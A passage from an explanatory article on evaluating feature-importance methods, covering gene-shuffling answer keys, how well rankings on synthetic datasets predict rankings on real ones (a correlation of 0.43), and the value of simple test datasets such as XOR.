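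**Shuffling** keeps the real outcome instead. Paillard and colleagues used data from 572 breast-cancer patients, with ten genes that earlier research had linked to cancer subtypes and 40 others. They shuffled the values of the 40 others across patients so they no longer predicted the subtype. Averaging predictions again identified the ten genes better than averaging scores. However, shuffling also breaks the links between irrelevant and relevant genes, which makes the irrelevant ones easier to reject than they would be in practice. The answer key also doesn't include how important each of the ten genes is, or whether any is redundant given the rest.

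### Do synthetic rankings predict real ones?

The benchmark by Passemiers and colleagues ran the same 21 methods on five synthetic datasets (the fifth imitates confounding) and 11 existing ones, so the results can be compared directly. Methods can be ranked by their average score on the synthetic datasets and by their average rank on the existing ones. The rank correlation between these two rankings is 0.43. Random forests came first in both, but TreeSHAP fell from second on the synthetic datasets to 18th on the existing ones, and mRMR fell from third to 19th. Without these two methods, the correlation is 0.73.

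Time limits explain part of the fall. The researchers stopped any run that took more than three days and ranked it last, which happened to TreeSHAP and mRMR on two datasets each. TreeSHAP also did very badly on some datasets where it finished within the limit.

The ranking on existing data is an imperfect standard. For most of these datasets, the researchers could judge a method only by how well a random forest predicted from its top features, which may favour importance scores from random forests. Many datasets also have so many useful features that it hardly matters which ones a method ranks highest. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every method that finished scored between 0.992 and 0.997. The differences were much larger on MADELON, but that dataset is artificial.

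A correlation of 0.43 suggests that synthetic results have some predictive value, but not enough to choose a method for a particular real dataset. It also doesn't show whether exact scores carry over, because both rankings depend only on which features a method selects.

### The case for simple tests

One defence of small, clean datasets is that a method's failure on them is informative however it performs on other data. A method that gives a constant column a positive score has a fault, and adding noise or a thousand more features would not remove it. The cause is also easier to find with simple data, because there are fewer possible explanations.

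This defence works best when the intended use also depends on the requirement the method failed. Mutual information did no better than picking features at random on the XOR dataset, but it ranked eighth of the 21 methods on the existing datasets. Passemiers and colleagues argue that most features in real datasets carry at least some information on their own, so a method that misses pure interactions can still be useful. A biologist might accept that limitation when looking for single genes that indicate a disease, but should not when looking for pairs of genes that matter only together.

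A small dataset can still be hard. The increasing-bins datasets have 1,000 classes, so a method's failure on them may be irrelevant to a dataset with two classes.
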